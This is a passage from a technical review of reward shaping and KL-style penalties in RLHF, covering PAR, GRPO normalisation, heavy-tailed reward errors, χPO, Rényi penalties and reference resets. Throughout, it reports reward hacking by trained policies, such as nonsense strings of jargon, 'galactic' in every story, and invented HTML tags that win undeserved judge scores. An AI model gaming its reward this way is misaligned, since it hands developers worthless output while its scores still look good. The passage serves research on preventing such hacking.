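The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model trained with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At every KL divergence from the starting model, the log-sigmoid produced a higher win rate than the raw score, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. It also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Comparing policies at equal divergence gives stronger evidence than comparing them at equal β, because the log-sigmoid needs a smaller β to reach the same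 divergence. For helpfulness, β ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid.

Neither part of the transformation worked alone. Centring the scores made no difference, as expected, since it subtracts the same constant from every response to a prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid to uncentred scores produced a worse policy than using the raw scores, because a score of zero has no fixed meaning in a Bradley–Terry model, so the reward may flatten while responses are still poor.

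### Preference as reward

Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward, which they call Preference As Reward (PAR), drops the logarithm. It samples M responses from the reference policy and uses the average

r_RL = (1/M)·Σ σ(r − r_ref,m),

where r_ref,m is the score of the m-th reference response. Each term is a preference probability, so PAR maximises an estimated win rate against the reference policy, which is IPO's objective with μ = π_ref, but it uses a reward model and new responses instead of fixed pairs.

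They trained Gemma 2 2B on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The reward model, which started from the same base model, scored the preferred response higher in about 70% of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3 judged the resulting responses against the supervised model's, so the AlpacaEval win rates below are not comparable with those from earlier sections, which used a different opponent. The figures are from the end of one pass over the data.

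| Shaping | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before PPO | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| None | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Mean–standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policy trained without shaping had collapsed by the end, even though its reward-model score was still rising. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced a nearly meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms.

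The methods differed less at their best checkpoints than these results suggest. Their length-controlled win rates there all lay between 69% and 72%, a range that sampling error on 805 questions could easily explain. Bounding the reward therefore gave developers a longer period in which they could stop training safely, but not a better policy than unshaped PPO stopped at the right time. The longer period helps because finding the best checkpoint requires a trustworthy measure other than the reward model's score, which improved throughout training.

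PAR and min–max were the two best methods, but when training was extended to two passes, min–max's win rate eventually fell while PAR's stayed high. PAR also kept a high win rate on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, where Fu and colleagues trained for one pass. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, but using none was much worse, which agrees with the earlier result for the log-sigmoid.

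A stronger KL penalty does not seem to explain all of PAR's advantage. When Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient β to 0.1 without shaping the reward, the policy reached about the same reward-model score as the PAR policy but had a lower win rate.

### Bounds that failed

The running clip bounds the reward at any given moment, yet its win rate fell to zero, probably because its limits move with the policy's scores. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, scores of 2 and 6 both earn a reward of 2, so the policy gains nothing by raising a score from 2 to 6. But it does gain by raising lower scores to 2, which also raises the mean. Once the mean has reached 4, the limits are 2 and 6. Scores of 2 or below now all earn 2 and a score of 6 earns 6, so the policy gains by going beyond 2.

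Fu and colleagues found that hacking began when the average score reached about 6, whether they used no shaping or used the running clip, mean–standard deviation or the log-sigmoid. The average score stayed below that level with PAR and min–max. A fixed ceiling also helped in their experiments, and lowering it raised the win rate. But the right ceiling depends on the reward model, because the scale and zero point of raw scores are arbitrary.

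Where the curve is steepest also matters. Fu and colleagues tested the function σ(3(z − 3)), which also lies between 0 and 1. Raising a centred score from 0 to 1 adds only 0.002 to this reward, compared with 0.23 for PAR. Raising it from 2 to 4 adds 0.90, compared with 0.10 for PAR. The policy improved slowly at first and later started to hack the reward despite its bounds. A bound therefore helps little if most of the reward is available only at scores where the reward model is unreliable.

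The log-sigmoid's result is harder to reconcile with its success in the earlier experiments. The log-sigmoid differs from the sigmoid at low scores. Moving from z = −6 to z = −2 adds 3.9 to the log-sigmoid but only 0.12 to the sigmoid, so a very bad response can still produce a large error for the critic. High scores can't be the cause, since moving from z = 2 to z = 6 adds about 0.12 to both. Also, 85% of the supervised model's responses start below the reference score, where the log-sigmoid is closest to the raw score. The earlier experiments also used a β of at least 0.02, which restrains the policy more than 0.005 does.

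Fu and colleagues recommended a reward with an upper bound in the version of their paper listed for ICML 2025. The current version recommends a bounded reward, which fits the evidence better because the log-sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower bound.

### Two variance theorems

Fu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the steadier critic. If every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, and the discount γ is below 1, then the return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). Its variance is therefore at most

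1/(1 − γ)².

The first assumption does not strictly hold, because the sigmoid bounds r_RL but not the KL term, −β·k. With β = 0.005, though, a token's log-ratio would have to reach 200 before the KL term alone exceeded 1, so violations should be rare.

A more serious problem is that the limit is too high to be useful. Fu and colleagues now use a discount of 0.999, for which the theorem allows a variance of 1,000,000, while raw scores with a standard deviation of 5 have a variance of only 25. An earlier version of the paper lists a discount of 1, to which the theorem does not apply.

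A simpler argument gives a much tighter limit. PAR gives r_RL only once, at the end of the response, and any quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. Discounting can only shrink that range, so the preference part of the return has a variance of at most 1/4 for any discount, while the KL part remains unbounded. This supports the claim that PAR gives the critic an easier target, but the same limit holds for min–max, so it cannot explain why PAR did better.

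A second theorem, in an earlier version, concerned the choice of the sigmoid. It states that among all rewards whose average is σ(z), σ(z) itself has the least variance. For example, giving the policy a random reward of 1 with probability σ(z) and 0 otherwise would produce the same average update but add variance. At z = 2, the random reward has a variance of 0.105, while σ(2) is always 0.88 and so has no variance.

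This is correct, but it compares the sigmoid only with noisier estimates of the same quantity. The same proof would show that log σ(z) is the best reward among those whose average is log σ(z), or that the raw score is the best among those whose average is the raw score. The result is therefore no reason to prefer the sigmoid to a clip or a ceiling. The current version of the paper keeps only the theorem about returns.

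The theory of the optimal policy doesn't explain PAR's stability either. When μ = π_ref, the earlier limit on KL divergence is 1/(2β), or 100 nats at β = 0.005. At the optimum, the reward difference between centred scores of 2 and 6 would still multiply the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 10 billion. PAR's benefit in these experiments must therefore come mostly from its effects during training, where it reduces critic errors and weakens the incentive to pursue high scores.

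### GRPO's built-in normalisation

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and calculates the advantage of each one by comparing it with the group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Linear shaping does not change the GRPO advantage, because multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, cancels out. Min–max and mean–standard deviation scaling are therefore redundant in GRPO as long as they apply the same transformation to every reward in the group. A sigmoid does have an effect, because it changes the relative distances between the rewards.

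The normalisation also prevents any advantage in a group of N responses from exceeding √(N − 1), however extreme the score. With five responses, the limit is 2. A single mistaken score can therefore produce only a moderately large update, which may be why Fu and colleagues at first saw no hacking when they trained Gemma 2 2B with GRPO and unshaped rewards. They attributed the lack of hacking to the normalisation and to GRPO not using a critic.

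An outlier can still distort the advantages of the other responses in its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a short, practical tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8 and a long one full of buzzwords scores 20. The mean is 9, so the useful answer receives an advantage of −0.15 and becomes less likely, while the long one receives +1.66.

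A sigmoid would fix part of this. Scores of 5.5 and 2.5 for the other two answers would reproduce the published advantages. With those scores and a reference response that scored 4, the advantages after a sigmoid would be 0.71 for the useful answer and 0.76 for the long one. The useful answer would become more likely, but the long one would still have a slightly higher advantage, since no increasing function can correct an error in the ranking. Pan and colleagues instead give less weight to scores about which the reward model is uncertain.

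Normalisation also undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening. Suppose a policy has improved so much that four responses to a prompt have centred scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their sigmoid rewards all lie between 0.997 and 1. GRPO divides the small differences between them by a similarly small standard deviation.

| Centred score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage without shaping | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
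| Advantage with the sigmoid | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The best response still has an advantage of 0.91, about two-thirds of its unshaped value, so the policy keeps moving towards higher scores. PPO normalises across a whole batch of prompts, which preserves more of the flattening. A bounded reward should therefore protect a policy less in GRPO than in PPO.

### Tests on larger models

The current version of Fu and colleagues' paper adds Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and compares PAR with unshaped rewards under several algorithms. PAR helped most in algorithms with a critic, when the critic's predictions became unstable.

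The new GRPO results reverse the earlier finding. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate of the policy trained without reward shaping fell from 68% to 52% during training, while PAR's stayed near 62%. On Qwen3 4B, the policy trained without shaping did slightly better than PAR, with a win rate of 84% compared with 81%. GRPO's normalisation therefore does not reliably prevent reward hacking, and a bounded reward can somewhat reduce performance where hacking isn't a problem.

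Hacking without a critic also occurs in a much larger model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on raw Bradley–Terry scores, using groups of 16 responses. In both tasks, the reward-model score kept rising after quality had peaked. The benchmark score for counselling conversations fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. The benchmark score for creative writing fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

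This shows that training without a critic is not sufficient protection. It is weaker evidence about GRPO's normalisation, because Baldo and colleagues subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. They also did not test a bounded reward. Their remedy subtracts 0.5 from the score for each undesirable habit that a judge finds in a response, and a separate language model updates the list of habits during training. This raised the final benchmark results to 3.80 and 60.5, above the peaks of the unpenalised runs. Changing what the reward measures can therefore improve the best policy, which bounding the reward did not do in Fu and colleagues' main experiment.

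Their scores also show why one fixed ceiling cannot suit every reward model. Late in training, the average score was about 1 in the counselling task and 12 in the writing task. A ceiling of 6, where hacking began in Fu and colleagues' runs, might have restrained the writing policy but would probably have had little effect on the counselling policy.

### The cost of saturation

Like any win rate against weak opponents, PAR's reward barely separates good responses from excellent ones. Improving a centred score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, from 2 to 4 adds 0.10, and from 6 to 8 adds 0.002. This does no harm if the reward model is wrong about high scores, but if it is right, the policy earns little extra reward for improving further.

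PAR compares every response with responses from the original reference policy, so more responses reach the flat part of the sigmoid as training succeeds. Newer, better reference responses would restore the incentive to improve, as stronger opponents do for IPO, but the bound would then move with the policy, as it does with the running clip. The change would help only if the reward model could still judge responses at the new level.

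Saturation can also come from the judge. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study generative reward models, which are language models that compare two responses in writing and then name the better one. In reinforcement learning, a common reward is the probability such a model gives to the verdict that a response beats an opponent, which is another response from the current policy. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and the opponent improves as the policy does. But if the judge reasons in writing before its verdict, the probability is often close to 0 or 1. Several responses that beat the opponent may then all receive a reward of almost 1, even if some are much better than others.

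Wang and colleagues instead have the judge compare the sampled responses with each other, and reward each response in proportion to its number of wins. Another version, which takes less compute, compares each response with a few fixed ones. Compared with rewards based on the verdict's probability, ranking raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3% and on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, from 8.0% to 11.2%. Part of the gain may come from comparing each response with several others instead of one.

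The ranking reward is also bounded. In a group of five, a response can win between zero and four comparisons. When the responses are ranked against each other, the average is always two wins, so the rewards cannot all approach the maximum together, however good the policy becomes. The probability reward's weakness was therefore its poor resolution among good responses, not its bound. But a ranking reward is always highest for the response the judge ranks first, so it lacks the protection against judge errors that PAR gains from flattening.

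## Reward errors that defeat the KL penalty, and stronger penalties

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, bounding the reward mainly made training steadier. A bound can also determine whether an optimal policy exists. If the reward model makes rare but enormous errors, the KL penalty fails no matter how strong it is, and either the reward or the penalty has to change.

### Light and heavy tails

A reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an error. The damage an error can do depends on how often extreme values occur among the reference policy's responses. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of a value above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as when a score exceeds t with probability 1/t².

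In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. They pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of the responses scoring above it to c/t, for a fixed c, keeping those responses' relative proportions. This adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(c/(t·P(score > t))), which goes to zero as t grows because −log P(score > t) grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy.

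If true quality is light-tailed, any rise in its average must shrink to zero as the KL divergence does. The policy therefore gains unlimited proxy reward without improving true quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

With the 1/t² tail, scores above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹² and average two million. Suppose a policy gives such responses 0.1% of the time, which makes them a billion times more likely. The divergence is

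0.001·log(10⁹) + 0.999·log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats,

and the average score rises by about 2,000. A threshold of 10¹² and a share of one in a million would cost only 0.00004 nats and add two million. If the scores were normally distributed, 0.02 nats could raise the average by at most a fifth of a standard deviation.

The closed form for the RLHF optimum fails in the same situation. The highest value the objective can reach is β·log Z, and Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite for a heavy-tailed r at any β. Raising β therefore helps no more than it does when DPO's log-odds are infinite. (An exponential tail counts as light, but Z is finite only if β is larger than the scale of the tail.)

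The theorem shows that harmful policies with low divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might still improve true quality. They think the failure is more likely when a developer holds the divergence at a target value, because the easiest way for the policy to raise its average score is then to make its rare exploits more extreme.

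### What a cap on the score guarantees

Suppose the developer caps every score at 10. The lowest possible score in the example is 1, so the capped scores span a range of 9. Pinsker's inequality says that the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. The average capped score is

E[r] = 1 + ∫ P(r > u) du, with u running from 1 to 10.

The policy can raise each probability in this integral by at most √(KL/2), so

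gain ≤ 9·√(KL/2) ≈ 0.9.

The best policy at this divergence would actually gain about 0.3, and the policy that exploited scores above a million would gain 0.008. For scores with a range of R, the gain is at most R·√(KL/2). This complements the 2R/β bound, which limits the divergence. But at 2 nats the limit on the gain equals the whole range, so it doesn't constrain policies like those of Song and colleagues, which ended 27 to 69 nats from the reference policy.

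A developer has to cap each response's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that if the developer instead applies a sigmoid to the policy's average score, the near-optimal policies have almost no divergence and no true benefit. In the example, an average of 2,000 brings the sigmoid to 1.

### Tails of two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were close to normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

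Because sampling rarely produces extreme scores, they also searched for token strings with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would produce it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). Training the model to produce this string 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02.

These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but they can't rule out rare failures. A sample of 16,000 will almost certainly miss a response that occurs once in a trillion attempts, and the example above relies on responses that rare. The search also covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

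### Bad responses below the cap

A cap limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain, but it does not correct errors in the proxy. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's responses is bad but receives the maximum score of 10, while all the others score 5. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives bad responses 96% of the time, even though its proxy gain is less than 5 and its divergence from the reference policy is only 6.4 nats.

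In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics, using a language model of the same size as the judge. The judge had the correct answer and gave scores from 1 to 5, so the reward was bounded. The policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without any penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty. In these experiments, policies got undeserved high scores by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags.

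Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that stronger optimisation keeps improving quality either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, but they also give a counterexample in which error depends on quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1 and is otherwise zero. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. They state that the average quality of responses above a score threshold goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually goes to 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. Their point still stands, since quality stops improving as the threshold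 rises. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why over-optimisation occurs with light-tailed reward models.

Capping can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose true reward, profit, is heavy-tailed. With a capped reward, the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### χPO: a penalty on the probability ratio

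A developer can also leave the reward unbounded and charge more for large changes in probability. The KL penalty charges for the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, so a response that has become a billion times more likely costs only 20.7 nats each time the policy gives it. The χ² divergence charges for the ratio itself. Apart from constants, it is

C = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

In the example with the 1/t² tail, moving 0.1% of the probability to scores above a million raises C from 1 to about one million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score can rise by at most √(C − 1) standard deviations under the reference policy. This bound covers any tail with finite variance, such as 1/t³, but not the 1/t² tail, which is the borderline case where the variance becomes infinite.

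Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this penalty into a variant of DPO called χPO. They add the KL divergence to the χ² divergence, which on its own fails Pipano and colleagues' condition for recovering rewards from the policy. The implicit reward becomes β·φ(t), where t is the ratio π_θ/π_ref and

φ(t) = t + log t.

The loss on a pair is

−log σ(clip(β·φ(t_w) − β·φ(t_l))),

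where the clip confines the difference to the range from −2R to 2R and the true rewards lie between 0 and R.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. To reach an implicit reward gap of 2, DPO has to make the preferred response 485 million times more likely, while χPO has to make it only 18 times more likely. But φ(t) is close to log t when t is small, so χPO does little to limit decreases in probability. It could also reach this gap just by making the rejected response about 180 million times less likely.

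The clip removes the incentive to widen a gap beyond 2R, so even a pair with unanimous preferences cannot push the policy indefinitely. It also removes the gradient from any pair misordered by more than 2R, so training cannot correct that pair directly.

At the χPO optimum, no response is more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty. This limit is why χPO needs weaker coverage than DPO. Huang and colleagues prove that with n preference pairs and a suitable β, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any chosen policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient for that policy. DPO's guarantee instead uses the coefficient for the worst-covered policy. They also construct a problem in which DPO's shortfall shrinks only as 1/log n, even at its best β, so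 halving it requires squaring the number of pairs.

The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and its constant includes e^(2R). A 99% preference requires R to be at least 4.6, which makes e^(2R) at least 9,801. The number of pairs needed grows with the square of that factor, so the result, like Song and colleagues' theorems, can't predict how many labels a method needs. The right β also depends on C, which a developer doesn't know.

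Huang and colleagues compared the methods on TL;DR summaries, with three runs per setting. The table gives win rates at the end of training.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of DPO and χPO are within sampling error of each other. χPO better tolerates a poor choice of β or too many passes, although its results also declined by the fourth pass at β = 0.05. At equal β, χPO also has a stronger penalty because it adds a χ² term to DPO's KL term.

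### Rényi penalties

The Rényi divergence has an order α, and higher orders give large ratios more weight:

D_α = log E[(π/π_ref)^(α−1)]/(α − 1), with responses drawn from π.

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and equals log C at α = 2. Moving 0.1% of the probability to scores above a million produces an order-2 divergence of 13.8 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats.

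Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the policy with the highest average reward under a limit on D_α. If the limit is too tight for the policy to give only top-scoring responses, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·max(r(x, y) − c, 0)^(1/(α−1)),

where the limit determines the threshold c. Under a KL limit, the reweighting is exponential. With c = 0 and α = 2, a response that scores 10 gains ten times as much as one that scores 1. With KL and β = 1, it gains 8,100 times as much. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation at c with limiting extreme scores, but it removes only low-scoring responses. The power law does the limiting.

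They prove that a fixed limit on D_α also limits the gain in reward if the probability of a score above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0, up to scale. A 1/t² tail is too heavy for this theorem, but Hölder's inequality still limits the gain for orders above 2. At order 3 and a divergence of 0.02, the average score in the example could rise from 2 to at most 2.55.

The guarantee requires a fixed limit on the divergence, whereas the experiments subtract β·D_α from the reward with β = 1. The two approaches are not equivalent when the reward has heavy tails. A policy that gives only responses scoring above t has a divergence of −log P(score > t) at every order. If that probability is exp(−t^θ), the penalty is β·t^θ and the reward increases by about t. For θ below 1, the increase eventually exceeds the penalty as t grows, for any β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

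Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising their size to the power 6, 8 or 10. At a power of 8, a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a reward of 2 becomes 256. With the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model, which was not used in training, rose and then collapsed. With D_α penalties of orders from 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. They saw the same contrast when the policy searched for nonsensical token strings that an unmodified reward model scored highly. Since D_α never decreases as α rises, the same β gives a stronger penalty at higher orders, and the experiments don't separate the effect of this added strength from the effect of treating large ratios differently.

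### Explicit Preference Optimization

*Explicit Preference Optimization* gives up the reward altogether. The target policy π* is the one whose own probabilities reproduce the preferences:

p(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = π*(y_1|x)/(π*(y_1|x) + π*(y_2|x)).

If 80% of judges prefer y_1 to y_2, π* should give y_1 four times as often. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proposes two losses, together called EXPO, that move the policy between π* and π_ref. The regression loss on a labelled pair is

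(p_θ − [λ·p_ref + (1 − λ)])²,

where p_θ and p_ref are the preferred response's share of the pair's combined probability under the trained and reference policies, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Every quantity is a probability, so the loss never exceeds 1. EXPO also averages probabilities instead of adding to log-odds. In the earlier example of a reference policy that gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time, its target for the correct answer at λ = 0.1 is 90%, compared with the 13% that IPO reaches at β = 0.1.

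The compositional loss is

log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)) + λ·KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

averaged over pairs and prompts. Here λ can be any positive number. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, the optimal probability of the preferred response is (1 + λ/2)/(1 + λ). This is 95% at λ = 0.1 and 75% at λ = 1, so the penalty still works where DPO's has no effect.

The paper proves that, unlike DPO and IPO, EXPO leaves the policy unchanged on prompts where the reference policy already equals π*, while improving it on others. This result requires labels that reflect the true preference probabilities. Suppose the true preference probability for a pair is 0.8, p_ref is also 0.8, and λ = 0.5. The regression loss has a target of 0.9 when the recorded label agrees with the majority and 0.4 when it does not. Over many labels the targets average 0.8, but a model that memorises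 one label per pair will fit either 0.9 or 0.4 instead.

In the three-response test described earlier, EXPO at a very small λ reached the true probabilities instead of always giving the best response. It also had higher win rates than either of the other two methods on dialogue and film reviews with Pythia 2.8B. But EXPO's regression loss constrains only labelled pairs, so it can't stop probability from moving to unseen text. Its compositional loss penalises this shift only lightly, as does Fisch and colleagues' version of the same KL term.

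### Clipped estimates of the KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, developers estimate the KL divergence by averaging log(π/π_ref) over sampled responses. A few extreme values can dominate the average, so some implementations clip each log-ratio to [−τ, τ]. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse how much the measured objective can then differ from the true one. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and divide the error into three parts.

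| Source of error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Finite sampling | (1 + 2βτ)·s |
| Reward model errors on new responses | √C·(root mean squared error on its training distribution) |
| Clipping | β·(average amount by which log-ratios exceed τ in size) |

With n prompts, K responses per prompt and confidence 1 − δ, s is √(log(4/δ)/(2n))·(1 + 1/√K). In the second row, C is the average ratio that χPO penalises, but it compares the policy's prompts and responses with those used to train the reward model. More samples reduce s but not the clipping error, because clipping permanently changes the objective.

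Clipping a share 2s of the responses best balances the first and last rows. At 95% confidence with four responses per prompt, that share is 14% for 1,000 prompts and 4.4% for 10,000. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic because τ is chosen from the same sample.

Clipping effectively bounds the penalty, which can undo the benefit of a bounded reward. For example, suppose a response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of e^(−200). At β = 0.05, a policy that always gives this response incurs a penalty of 10, which no reward between 0 and 1 can offset. Clipping at τ = 10 reduces the penalty to 0.5, so the policy gets a higher penalized reward than the reference policy if the reference policy's average reward is below 0.5.

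### Moving the reference policy

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round of training reaches its optimum, it reweights the current policy by exp(r/β), as in the closed form, so after k rounds

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(k·r(x, y)/β).

So k resets act like a single penalty of strength β/k. In the first section's example with two responses and β = 1, the probability of the better response rises from 20% to 40% after one round, 65% after two and 97% after five. A bounded reward no longer caps the total drift, because the bound grows with k, from 2R/β to 2Rk/β. IPO's target margin likewise grows from 1/(2β) to k/(2β).

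*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that updating the reference policy during training improved DPO and IPO. Its trust-region methods either copy the current policy into the reference at fixed intervals (hard updates) or blend the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step (soft updates). The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

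| Starting model and method | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 8B base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |

The fixed-reference results come from an earlier paper. The new experiments copied its set-up, but small differences in training could still account for part of the gains.

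Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that updates help by restoring the curvature of DPO's loss, which shrinks as margins grow. An update returns every margin to zero, where the curvature peaks, but this also restores the full gradient. With the freely adjustable margin from earlier and β = 0.1, a DPO run that reaches h = 23 with a fixed reference would reach 50 with ten evenly spaced updates. Curvature also poorly explains the gain for IPO, which was the largest, because IPO's loss has the same curvature at every margin. IPO may instead have benefited from moving further than its fixed target allowed.

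Too frequent updates do harm, as the β/k rule would predict. On TL;DR summaries with Pythia 2.8B, copying the policy every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO in 47% of comparisons and lost in 42%, while copying it every 64 steps won 30% and lost 60%. But the updates do more than weaken the penalty. Once divergence from the original model was large, the versions trained with updates scored higher than ordinary DPO and IPO at the same divergence.

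### Resets and gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets in reinforcement learning on TL;DR summaries. They used the same large reward model to label the training pairs and evaluate the results.

| Model | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
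| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO on three of the four models but made little difference to DPO, in contrast to Gorbatovski and colleagues' results. Ackermann and colleagues also derive the β/k rule, but no fixed β they tried on Pythia 1B matched the resets. The ideal optimum therefore can't explain the improvement, so the path of training must matter.

They attribute it to the size of the policy's gradient. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and then shrank, as long as training continued after the reward stopped rising. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. They argue that a policy exploiting a reward model's mistake often sits on a narrow peak, where small changes to its parameters would lower the reward sharply. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually between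 similar responses, neither of which strictly holds for text.

Gradient regularisation aims for the same effect directly, by maximising

E[r] − γ·‖∇E[r]‖²,

where γ sets the strength. To estimate the gradient of the extra term, the method computes the policy gradient twice, at the current parameters and after a small step along the gradient, and divides the difference by the size of the step. This made each policy update take 150 milliseconds instead of 60, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

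Gradient regularisation without a KL penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's win rate on general instructions to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty and 49.2% for resets. In the experiment with the 1-to-5 judge, accuracy reached 67.8%, compared with 55.5% with the KL penalty. The method does not limit drift or the size of the reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a mistake that lies on a flat region of the reward. A sigmoid reward makes this more likely because it is flat wherever scores are high, even when the reward model is wrong.

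### Penalties do not repair the proxy

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that keeping the policy near a reference suppresses useful improvement and obscures the question of what training should optimise. The objection is fair insofar as a divergence doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A large C might mean that the policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model, or to give excellent answers that used to be rare.

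Their alternative assumes that the true rewards for a prompt differ from the scores by a total of at most δ. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the true rewards. If two responses score 1 and 0.5 and δ = 1, the solution gives the higher-scoring one 75% of the time. When δ is at most 0.5, it always gives the higher-scoring one, and as δ grows, it approaches an even split. The calculation uses no reference policy, so with a very large δ the ideal language model would produce random text. In practice, the method samples responses from the policy and adds a bonus to their GRPO rewards. Its score from a held-out reward model peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

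This method hedges against errors in the proxy without correcting them. In Tang and colleagues' bound, the reward model's contribution to the error is √C times its error on its own training distribution. A penalty can lower only C. New preference labels on the current policy's responses can lower both factors by making the reward model more accurate and bringing its training data closer to what the policy now produces.

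## Measured over-optimisation with bounded and unbounded rewards

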